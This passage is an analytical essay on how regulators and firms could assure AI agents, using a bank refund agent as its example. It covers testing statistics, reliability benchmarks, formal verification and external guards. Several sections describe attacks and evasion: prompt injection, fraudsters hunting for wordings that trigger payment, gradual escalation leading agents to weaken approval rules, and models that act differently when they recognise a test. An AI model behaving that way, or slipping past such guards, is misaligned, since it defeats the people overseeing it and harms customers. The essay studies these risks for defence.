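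Randomness and open-endedness are separate problems. Gambling regulators approve slot machines, which are random by design, because everyone knows what the machine is supposed to do and a laboratory can check the odds. The software that runs Python programs can be perfectly repeatable, yet nobody could list the hazards of everything people might run on it. Engineers can measure an agent's randomness by repeating a request, and can reduce it without removing any of the agent's abilities. They can reduce open-endedness only by restricting the tasks, tools or setting, which makes the agent less general.

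### People are general-purpose too

Employers already put general-purpose workers into regulated jobs. A bank hires a clerk without listing everything the clerk could do, which includes stealing. It defines a role, checks that the applicant has the skills, limits what the clerk may approve and supervises the work. Medical boards license doctors without a theory of how their brains work, and the FDA is considering a similar approach to medical AI. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) compares an agent to a recruit with wide general knowledge and no experience of the field, who needs a defined mission, authority and place of work.

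This is a good answer to the objection that a general ability to do other things rules out approval. The comparison also helps with hazard analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest anticipating the hazards of AI by asking what an incompetent or malicious person might do in the same position, or what such people might do to the system. They think Microsoft should have foreseen what happened to Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. In less than a day, users had taught it to post racist messages. Human error rates can also suggest a failure rate to start from, although the public may want a lower one, as with driverless cars.

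However, a licence covers a particular role. A doctor's licence does not permit even a very capable doctor to fly an airliner. The comparison with licensing therefore supports approving a general-purpose model for a bounded job, such as refunding fees, but gives little support for approving an agent to do whatever its users ask.

Testing has limits even for bounded jobs. A medical exam covers a small part of what a doctor needs to know, and examiners trust it partly because they have long experience of how people who pass go on to perform. They have much less experience with agents, whose mix of strengths and weaknesses differs from a person's. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that people and AI systems form different models of the world, so people may misjudge how a system will behave. This matters even when the system is as capable as a person. An agent might know the fee rules better than any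 clerk and still follow a prompt injection that a clerk wouldn't take seriously.

Every copy of an agent may also share the same blind spot, which could then affect many more customers than a single clerk's would. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a general-purpose model, though harder to assure, should perhaps meet a higher standard than any single application built on it because it will face more demands in total.

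Finally, a bank leaves many rules out of a clerk's instructions because it expects clerks to know them already. For example, it has no written rule against refunding a fee just because the customer phrased the request as a poem. Managers can rely on clerks' judgment in such cases because they have a lifetime's experience of other people. For an agent, the bank would need either to write such rules down or to find evidence that the agent doesn't need them.

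## Can testing show that an agent is reliable enough?

The most direct evidence that an agent doesn't need a written rule is a long record of good behaviour without one. The bank could test its refund agent on thousands of complaints, have employees mark the results and count the mistakes. Even a perfect score would prove less than most people expect.

### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose the agent wrongly pays a complaint with probability p, and that each complaint is an independent trial with the same p. The chance of no wrong payments in n complaints is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long clean record would be very unlikely, so the bank can rule out any p that gives such a record less than a 5% chance. The largest p it cannot rule out satisfies

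(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a particular complication can say only that the risk is probably below 3%.

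The bank therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to claim a failure rate below one in 1,000, and about three million to claim a rate below one in a million. If one trial fails, the second number rises to about 4.7 million.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows the limit in another way. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run without failure for some period should give it only an even chance of running without failure for the same period again. By the same formula, after an agent has handled 3,000 complaints without failure, the chance that it will handle the next 1,000 without failure is 75%. The observer can be more confident only by starting with good reasons to trust the program, such as an understanding of its design.

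Testing a system to the reliability that aviation demands would take impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, seeing a single failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. The first is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, removing six bugs cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first,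 which leaves those that rarely cause any. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

The second shortcut is to have several separately written programs vote. If three versions failed independently, each on one input in a million, two would fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly. Likewise, a bank that used a second language model to check the first could not multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both would fail.

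Butler and Finelli note that testing becomes feasible for a system that receives inputs slowly in service but can process them quickly in a test. This gives agents an advantage over autopilots, since the bank could run thousands of copies of its agent overnight. Marking the answers would be the bottleneck. If an employee needed five minutes to decide whether a complaint had merit, three million complaints would take about 125 years of full-time work.

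### Errors over many steps

Customers care about how often the whole task fails, and a task may take an agent many steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability s, and one failed step ruins the task, a task of k steps succeeds with probability s^k.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 82% |
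| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 98% |

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step will therefore fail almost two in five tasks of 50 steps. This is another reason a narrow agent is easier to approve. The refund agent needs about four steps, but a general-purpose agent working on a large project may need hundreds.

Real agents do not follow the formula exactly. An agent that notices a mistake can correct it, which makes the formula too pessimistic. An early misunderstanding can also cause a string of later mistakes.

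Researchers disagree about which effect is stronger. Ord found in 2025 that agents' results on software tasks fitted well with a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task, but concluded in 2026 that the risk falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data Ord used cannot settle this. If tasks vary in difficulty, agents will tend to fail the hard ones early, and the risk will seem to fall even if it is constant within every task. When Zhao looked at repeated runs of the same tasks, one dataset gave evidence against a falling risk, but the result from a newer one depended on how researchers had estimated the time humans would need. Until someone settles the question, a bank has no good basis for predicting performance on long tasks from tests of short ones.

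### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Developers often let an agent try a task several times and count it as solved if any attempt works. This makes sense for a programmer who can run the tests and keep the version that passes. A bank gets only one attempt at each complaint, and it needs the agent to handle similar complaints well every time.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out the two standard measures. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability ρ, then over k independent attempts

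pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k and pass^k = ρ^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability ρ = 0.9, then for ten attempts pass@k is practically 100% and pass^k is 35%.

An average success rate does not show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the others averages 50%, and so does an agent that solves every task half of the time. The bank could use the first agent by giving it only the tasks it always solves, but it could not safely give the second agent any task.

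Several studies from 2026 ran agents repeatedly on the same tasks to see how consistently they succeed. *ORAgentBench* (2026) covers planning problems such as those in operations research. Over three runs, an agent based on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47 of its 107 tasks at least once, but only 14 all three times. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, and 12 of them every time.

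*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) is closer to the bank's case. It tests agents on 507 business workflows in areas such as retail, insurance and online banking, and checks whether they leave the company's records in the right state. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts, but completed only 47.5% of the workflows correctly in all 20 attempts. For the open model Kimi-K3, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%.

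These drops are large, but Opus 5's failures were concentrated in certain workflows, and it was consistent on nearly half. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every workflow, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them 20 times in a row. A company could in principle restrict the agent to the workflows it handled consistently, but it should not assume that they are safe, because 20 clean runs still allow a failure rate of up to 14% on any one workflow.

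Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied how reliability has changed over time. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. These were GAIA, whose 165 tasks require web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench, in which simulated airline customers ask for refunds and booking changes. A task scored 1 for consistency if all five runs succeeded or all five failed, and 0.36 if four of the five had the same result.

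Consistency was low for all the models. An overall reliability score, which also covered sensitivity to rewording and how well the models judged their own chances of success, improved only slightly over the two years even though accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, perhaps because τ-bench's customer service tasks are more structured. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

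The overall score is stricter than a bank would need, because it penalises an agent for taking its steps in a different order or using a different amount of computing power. Neither would matter to a customer who receives the right refund. Other results in the study are more worrying for the bank. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Most models' confidence in their answers there was also no better than chance at separating successes from failures, so the bank could not rely on the agent to refer the cases it was likely to get wrong.

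Some evidence suggests that stronger models are becoming more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, on finding the causes of faults in computer systems, with three attempts at each case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol. But the share solved on some attempts and not others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol, depending on the software around the model.

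Greater consistency does not help if the agent is consistently wrong. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, includes a group of tasks on which 11 of 13 agents never got every decision right in all three attempts. The failures recurred across attempts, so running those agents again would not have helped. Disagreement between runs can at least be a warning sign. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that agents that took different sequences of actions on the same question were more likely to fail. The bank could run its agent twice before paying anything, and send the complaint to an employee if the answers differed.

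### Why rising capability does not settle the matter

AI agents became much more capable while researchers were making these measurements. A common measure of capability is the "time horizon", which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half of the time. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

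Another benchmark, the Remote Labor Index, tests agents on real freelance projects, and reviewers judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

This is rapid progress, but a time horizon is the task length at which an agent fails half the time, and even the best-scoring agent on the index fell short on most projects. Neither figure is a failure rate for simple work, on which agents do much better. If the risk of failure were constant per minute of human work, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete 99% of 23-minute tasks and 99.9% of two-minute tasks, which might be good enough for refunds.

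However, that calculation depends mainly on the assumption of constant risk, which Zhao says the data cannot confirm. Zhao cites work by Moss in which allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length changed even the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. An estimate of the 99.9% horizon would be even less certain. In another analysis that Zhao cites, requiring four successes in a row instead of one made the 50% horizon about 2.4 times shorter. A long horizon gives the bank reason to expect good results on refunds, but the bank would still have to test the agent on refunds.

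### Whether the trials resemble real use

The 3/n bound depends on independent trials drawn from the same population as future cases. Both conditions are easy to violate.

Repeating a test does not produce a new independent case. Milletarì and Kundu show this with a simulation of 20 tasks, each attempted 20 times. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the average success rate. The correct figure is 7.3 points, because the experiment contains only 20 tasks and another 20 might be harder. More attempts at the same tasks would not remove this uncertainty. Three million clean trials would therefore have to use three million different complaints, rather than 3,000 complaints run 1,000 times each.

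The complaints must also be typical. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment, and that the same operating system may crash far more often at one site than at another. If employees invent the test complaints, they will probably write more clearly than real customers. Rabanser and colleagues found that models usually handled tool failures and changes in database format well, but that some did noticeably worse when the researchers merely reworded the request. Rewording mattered less on τ-bench than on GAIA, where a slightly different reading could lead the agent to run an entirely different web search.

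Tests can also mark agents wrongly. An earlier team had found errors, such as incorrect answers and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. A test with errors at close to that rate could not distinguish an agent that fails once in 1,000 cases from one that fails once in 20.

Attackers cause a deeper problem because they choose their inputs. If one wording in a million makes the refund agent pay a baseless claim, random testing would probably miss that wording even after hundreds of thousands of trials, but fraudsters would look for it and reuse it.

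*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond when a user works gradually towards a harmful request. In a simulated office, the user first asks for harmless changes to files and later for a dangerous one, such as weakening an approval rule. The study counted a failure only if the agent changed a file into an unsafe state. Across nine models this happened in 44.4% of cases, with a range from 20.5% to 92.9%. A test with only the harmless requests would have made the agents look like competent office assistants. The bank cannot use these rates to predict how often its own agent will fail, because that depends on how many attackers it has and how hard they try. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out attacks, so their results do not help here either.

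A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If an agent is more careful in tests than at work, additional trials will only measure its test behaviour more precisely. The bank can reduce this problem by giving the agent real complaints as they arrive and recording what it would have done, while employees make the actual decisions. However, the agent might still notice that its payments never go through.

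### What testing is good enough for

Littlewood and Strigini consider testing a sound way to establish modest levels of reliability, and Bloomfield and Rushby think testing alone can suffice for "everyday risks". Wrongly paying a $35 refund is such a risk. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 complaints a year and its agent handles a random sample of 3,000 without a wrong payment. The bank can then be 95% confident that the agent will make at most about 100 wrong payments a year, as long as complaints stay the same. If nobody can get more than $50 without an employee's approval, the bank would lose at most about $5,000 a year, and it might lose more if clerks did the work.

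The same 3,000 trials establish much less about rare and serious failures. Even if the agent never disclosed another customer's transactions in those trials, the bank could still expect up to 100 disclosures a year, and it cannot undo a disclosure. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would require testing the agent on as many complaints as the bank receives in 30 years. The bank therefore needs a different kind of evidence about disclosures, although testing is enough for the refunds.

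Whether anyone reviews the agent's work matters as much as how much harm a mistake would do. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers widely use AI assistants even though they often make mistakes, because a person sees the code before it takes effect. They argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. The bank could first have the agent draft decisions for clerks to approve, then let it pay refunds by itself once it has a sufficient record. This only works if the clerks actually check the drafts, which becomes less likely as the agent improves.

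Testing is also good for comparing versions of an agent. The bank can learn that a new model makes more mistakes than the old one on the same complaints without knowing the exact failure rate, but it needs enough cases and repeated runs. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, three runs of the same agent with the weaker model scored 62%, 69% and 76%, so a comparison based on a single run could easily have led to the wrong choice.

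### Watching the agent after release

Once the agent is in use, every complaint it handles, including those from fraudsters, is a realistic trial. The bank can increase the agent's use in steps, much as a new type of aircraft starts with a small fleet.

A live record is only useful if the bank learns about the failures. Customers whose valid complaints the agent rejects will often protest, but those who receive money they are not owed have little reason to mention it. Employees would therefore have to review a random sample of cases in full. If they reviewed 300 a month and found no mistakes, the bank could estimate that the agent failed in less than about 1% of that month's cases. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend rerunning tests at regular intervals and investigating incidents, as airlines do, to find out whether an agent has become less reliable as its surroundings changed.

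Monitoring limits how long a fault can cause harm, but it cannot prevent the first failure. That is acceptable when the failure is a mistaken refund that the bank can recover. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend relying on recovery where some failures are tolerable, and rule it out where the harm would be irreversible or otherwise too serious.

Changes to the agent also limit how much evidence the bank can collect. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, so confidence in the repaired program must come largely from running it again. If the bank replaced its model every six months, each version would handle about 50,000 complaints. Even if employees checked every one and found no mistakes, the bank could not show a failure rate below about one in 17,000.

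## Can the model itself be proved safe?

The bank could not show by testing that the refund agent almost never discloses another customer's transactions, because that would take millions of test complaints. A proof would cover every possible complaint. If someone could prove such a property of the model itself, the bank would have much less need for checks around it.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

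Many people think a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 makes such a proof impossible. The theorem applies to properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever discloses data, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it does.

The proof relies on Turing's result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever discloses a customer's data. Take any program P, and write a new program Q that runs P, discards its output and then discloses a customer's data. Q discloses the data only if P stops. By checking Q, we would find out whether P stops, which contradicts Turing's result.

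Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, builds on this to argue that no procedure can certify highly expressive AI systems "infallibly, completely, and tractably". An infallible procedure never passes an unsafe system, a complete one passes every safe system, and a tractable one finishes in a reasonable time. Real computers are finite, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search could settle the question for one fixed finite system, but the search might take impossibly long, as it would for chess. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 also rules out any single procedure that covers all finite systems. For systems that rewrite themselves, the paper shows that under certain conditions no procedure can always tell in advance whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change.

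The classical theorems are not in dispute, but they do not rule out certifying a particular product. They show that no single procedure can give the right answer about every program, whereas an assessor needs an answer about only one product and can refuse it even if it is safe. Rice's theorem applies equally to conventional software, yet authorities have certified aircraft software for decades.

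Many tools for checking software already work this way. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026), a computer scientist's account of two decades in the field, describes verification tools that simplify a program by discarding detail. They never miss a fault of the kind they look for, but they may report faults that do not exist. A verifier can therefore be infallible if it is allowed to reject some safe systems. Since a verifier that rejected everything would also be infallible, its practical value depends on how many useful systems it accepts, which Rice's theorem does not help to determine. The result about self-modification likewise does not prevent the bank from stopping its agent after each change until someone has checked the new version.

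For a language model, the number of possible inputs is a more serious obstacle than undecidability. If developers limit the length of its prompts and replies, the model always stops. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which derives a limit similar to Rice's for behaviour over an unlimited future, notes that simulation can check any fixed number of steps in a fixed environment. But the bank does not know which complaints will arrive. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try all of them. A feasible proof must instead cover a large set of inputs at once, using a compact description of the set.

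### Floridi's conjecture

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system cannot be both fully general and certifiably safe as it changes. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had already proposed a formula for a similar trade-off. Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, suggests that every "sufficiently expressive" AI system M satisfies

C(M) · S(M) ≤ k

where k is a constant below 1 that is the same for all systems. C(M) is the system's certainty, which is one minus its probability of error on the input it handles worst. S(M) is its scope, the Kolmogorov complexity of the set of possible inputs plus that of the set of possible outputs. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A pocket calculator is meant to have high certainty and a small scope, and GPT-4 the reverse.

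Floridi presented this as an open conjecture and suspected that it would turn out to be an "empirical regularity" rather than a theorem. *No Universal Hyperbola* (Immediato, 2025) shows that the published form is false under both standard definitions of Kolmogorov complexity. Under one, every set has a complexity of at least 1, so every system has a scope of at least 2 and the conjecture would require its certainty to be below one half; the pocket calculator is a counterexample. Under the other, Immediato constructs a system that always matches its specification and whose scope can be made as large as desired.

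Floridi never defined "sufficiently expressive", so Immediato had to supply a definition, and the formula might hold under a narrower one. The formula also measures scope by Kolmogorov complexity, which can be small even when the scope is enormous. The set of all texts of up to a million characters, for example, has low complexity because a very short program can list it.

The informal idea that behaviour becomes harder to guarantee as capability grows remains plausible, since a narrow system is easier to specify and check. But no known formula would let a bank calculate how much certainty it would lose by giving its agent another tool.

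### What researchers can prove about neural networks

Verification tools for neural networks make the problem manageable by checking one network on a limited set of inputs. The user gives a range for each input and a condition the output must meet everywhere in those ranges.

A toy example shows the method many of these tools use. A network takes two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and outputs max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x). We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each term can reach 1, so a simple tool calculates that the sum might reach 2 and cannot prove the claim. The true maximum is 1, because at most one term can be above zero at a time. The tool can get a tighter bound by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is at most 0.5, the terms can reach at most 0.5 and 1. If x is at least 0.5, they can reach at most 1 and 0.5. The sum is therefore at most 1.5 in both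 cases, which proves the claim. The tool never proves a false claim because it never underestimates the maximum, but a large network may need far too many splits.

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes its 25 sets of problems. One set uses ACAS Xu, 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs, 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When researchers first checked properties of these networks, some checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. Verifiers can also have bugs, so a wrong answer loses 150 points, while a right one earns 10.

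The competition's networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, whereas large language models have billions. The largest network classifies photographs, and the tools try to establish only whether small changes to the pixels of a particular photograph could change its label. One set of problems uses vision transformers, which have the same basic design as most language models. Transformers are hard to verify, so the set includes only small ones, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The property to be proved is that a given picture keeps its label if no colour value changes by more than 1/255. These networks label only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly, so a label that is proved stable may still be wrong.

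Another set of problems is closer to medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters uses them to sort the sentences into two classes. Such a network could screen what people type into a medical chatbot. For each sentence, the researchers generated rewordings, found the smallest box containing all the resulting points, and asked the tools to prove that the small network puts the whole box in the right class. A proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box, the language model that produces the numbers, or the chatbot's replies.

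Nobody can state "gives sound medical advice" as a property of this kind. The user would need to list every way a patient might describe a problem and give a condition on the reply's wording that holds exactly when the advice is sound. But the same words can be sound advice for one patient and harmful for another. Ibuprofen is a reasonable suggestion for most people with a headache but a bad one for someone with kidney disease, who may type the same question without mentioning the disease.

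Researchers can prove narrow claims about full-sized language models. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that calculates upper and lower limits on the probability that a model's reply to a single prompt will pass an automatic check, such as whether it leaks private information. The tool uses the model's next-token probabilities to follow the most likely continuations and add up the probabilities of complete replies. If the replies that pass the check add up to 90% and those that fail add up to 3%, the true chance of passing is between 90% and 97%, whatever the unexplored replies contain.

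Wadhwa and colleagues tried this on five models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. With the same budget, the tool identified up to 7.6 times more risky prompts than a random-sampling method. The bank could use such a tool to bound the chance that the model's reply to one particular complaint contains another customer's account number. To draw any conclusion about complaints in general, it would have to sample complaints at random, and the result would have the same limits as testing. The bound also depends entirely on the check, and Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification.

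Developers could instead train models that are easier to verify, for example by limiting how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that such limits conflict with what a capable model has to do. Adding "not" to a question is a small change, but it should often reverse the answer.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

A more ambitious proposal aims for guarantees about effects on the world. David Dalrymple and colleagues set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts:

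- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may instead bound the probability of a violation.

A world model for refunds could be quite simple. It would describe accounts, fees and payments, and it could be accurate because the bank's ledger is already a formal system, in which the amount refunded is whatever the database records. A medical agent's world model would have to predict what patients do with the advice and how their bodies respond.

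Critics object that nobody has such a model or is close to building one. A proof applies to a mathematical description, and the available descriptions of bodies and human behaviour are rough. In 2022, one of the most detailed simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a stripped-down genome. Even a perfect model of the human body would need data about each patient that no clinic collects. Engineers used formal methods to check for internal faults in the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely.

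Proponents reply that a useful safety claim may need far less than a full simulation. A DNA synthesiser could be built to reject any sequence on a list of known pathogens, and proving this would not require a model of the human body. A world model can also be conservative, allowing for many possible outcomes where the science is uncertain. If observations contradict the model, a monitor can switch the system to a safe fallback.

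This reply is convincing for narrow claims but not for much else. A list of known pathogens does not include new ones. A pessimistic model of patients would also rule out most useful medical advice, because almost any drug could harm someone. The verifier would be infallible but would reject nearly every agent a hospital might want.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on these ideas called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple first directed. According to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme originally set out to demonstrate that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical domains. It changed course in November 2025. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that frontier models had improved so quickly that extending the programme's mathematical tools made more sense than funding specialised AI systems to use them.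 ARIA has cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop a general-purpose workflow, according to its *Safeguarded AI* web page. The programme now concentrates on the tools and on cybersecurity, where most of what has to be modelled is software.

One of the projects it funds, Keystone, aims to verify the software that runs language models for many users at once. Donaldson, who works on it, explains that this software has an unusually clear specification, because the model's weights define exactly which calculation it should perform. A proof would establish that the server performs that calculation correctly, but not that the calculation produces good answers.

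### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, few companies could afford proofs even about conventional software. Donaldson gives the example of seL4, a verified operating system kernel whose 8,700 lines of code needed a proof of about 165,000 lines. When the developers added one feature, updating the proof took about a person-year.

AI models can now write such proofs. Nobody needs to trust the model, because a conventional program checks every step and rejects any proof that contains a mistake, so the model's errors waste only time and computing power. Donaldson, who had never used the proof language Lean before, completed a sizeable proof in it with AI help.

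In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof had 17 million lines of Lean, about 100 times as many as the seL4 proof. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed within the week, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

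Proofs that are easier to produce should make verified software much more common, and may also make certificates easier to keep up to date. Donaldson cites growing evidence that language models are good at repairing proofs after the code changes, so a supplier could renew its proof with every release.

They help less with proofs about the AI model itself. Donaldson doubts that AI fundamentally changes the limits of automatic verification, since even a clever language model cannot reduce the number of states a system has. A proof about a conventional program can follow its designers' reasoning, but nobody designed a language model's weights one by one, and there may be no short explanation of why the model never produces a certain kind of reply.

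Even with an unlimited supply of proofs, people would still have to decide what to prove. To trust the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, someone has to read the final statement and the definitions it uses, though nobody has to read all 17 million lines. That statement is short and mathematicians agree on what it means, but no comparable statement defines sound medical advice or fair treatment of customers. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists a "translation bottleneck" among the field's open problems. It also finds that classical formal methods are hard to apply directly to models that involve randomness and work in ordinary language.

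Letting an AI model choose the statement does not solve this. *Grading the Graders* (2026) discusses a system in which a language model writes its reasoning as statements in Lean. Lean checks the proof of each statement, but whether the statements are the right ones and cover every case still depends on the model. Donaldson therefore advises special care before letting AI write both the specification and the proof.

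The bank might ask for a proof that its agent never discloses another customer's data, and receive a valid proof that no reply contains another customer's account number. That proof would still allow a reply that named the customer and listed her recent payments. Proofs that are easy to produce are most useful where the bank can state its requirement exactly, as it can for the total refunded on a fee. For a rule like that, the bank can prove its claim about the payment software without proving anything about the model.

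## How can software around the model guarantee behaviour?

Engineers can prove a claim about the payment software without proving anything about the model, a strategy Bloomfield and Rushby call the "dependability" perspective. Engineers who adopt it trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with guards, which are simpler components they can verify by conventional means. Under the "trustworthiness" perspective, they seek assurance for the AI itself through careful training, testing and built-in safeguards. Many systems need some of both, but Bloomfield and Rushby lean towards guards because so little is understood about how a trained model works. Engineers have long used similar methods to build critical systems, including cars, around bought-in software of uncertain quality.

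Bloomfield and Rushby also want the guards outside the model. Developers often train a model to refuse certain requests or put prohibitions in its prompt, but these safeguards depend on the model's own interpretation of the situation, so if it misinterprets a complaint, they start from the same error. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that internal safeguards can help but see no way to assure how much.

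As models improve, minor failures are expected to become rarer without much change in the serious ones. An example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman illustrates why. One system has 100 serious faults that each cause a failure once in 100 million uses. Another has 100,000 serious faults that each cause one once in 100 billion uses. Both fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, the first system's developers will have seen practically all of its faults, while the second's will have seen about 1%.

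How much a guard can guarantee depends largely on the information it needs. If an AI-controlled drone has to stay inside a fixed block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can locate the drone and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, so no part of the guard relies on AI. A driverless car's guard would probably itself rely on machine learning, so the assurance is weaker. Designers can sometimes change the job to make a strong guard possible, for example by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track.

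The refund agent is like the drone in this respect. The refund amount, the account it goes to and the fees the customer has paid are all entries in the bank's database, which ordinary software can read exactly.

### Reference monitors

The idea of sending every action through one small checker comes from computer security. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set it out for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Some users could write and run their own programs, so a hostile user might take over the machine and read secret files. Anderson's panel recommended a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what the program's user may do.

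The mechanism that makes these comparisons must be tamper-proof, check every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson saw no basis for certifying a system as secure unless the mechanism met all three requirements.

Anderson used a commercial operating system of the time as an example. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but this check stopped whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the checker either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse completely. Every known team that had tried to break into systems of this period had succeeded. Anderson added that a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown. The bank is in the same position when it tests its agent for rare disclosures and finds none.

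The three requirements also apply to an agent, which an assessor can treat like a program from a possibly hostile user. The refund agent must have no tool that can edit the refund rules. It must not hold a password that would let it reach the payment system by another route, such as a web browser. The rules and the software that applies them must be simple enough for an assessor to check in full. If the bank let the agent run code, the bank would have to isolate that code, because it could otherwise bypass the checks.

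### A simple backup for a complex controller

Control engineers arrived at a similar design while solving a different problem. The best-performing controller for an aircraft or a robot may be too complicated to verify, while one simple enough to verify may perform poorly. Crenshaw (2008) describes the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha published in 2001 and which combines the safety of a simple controller with the features of a complex one. The complex controller normally runs the machine. A decision module monitors the result and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover. The Boeing 777 applies this principle, with new flight-control software for normal use and a secondary controller derived from the older 747.

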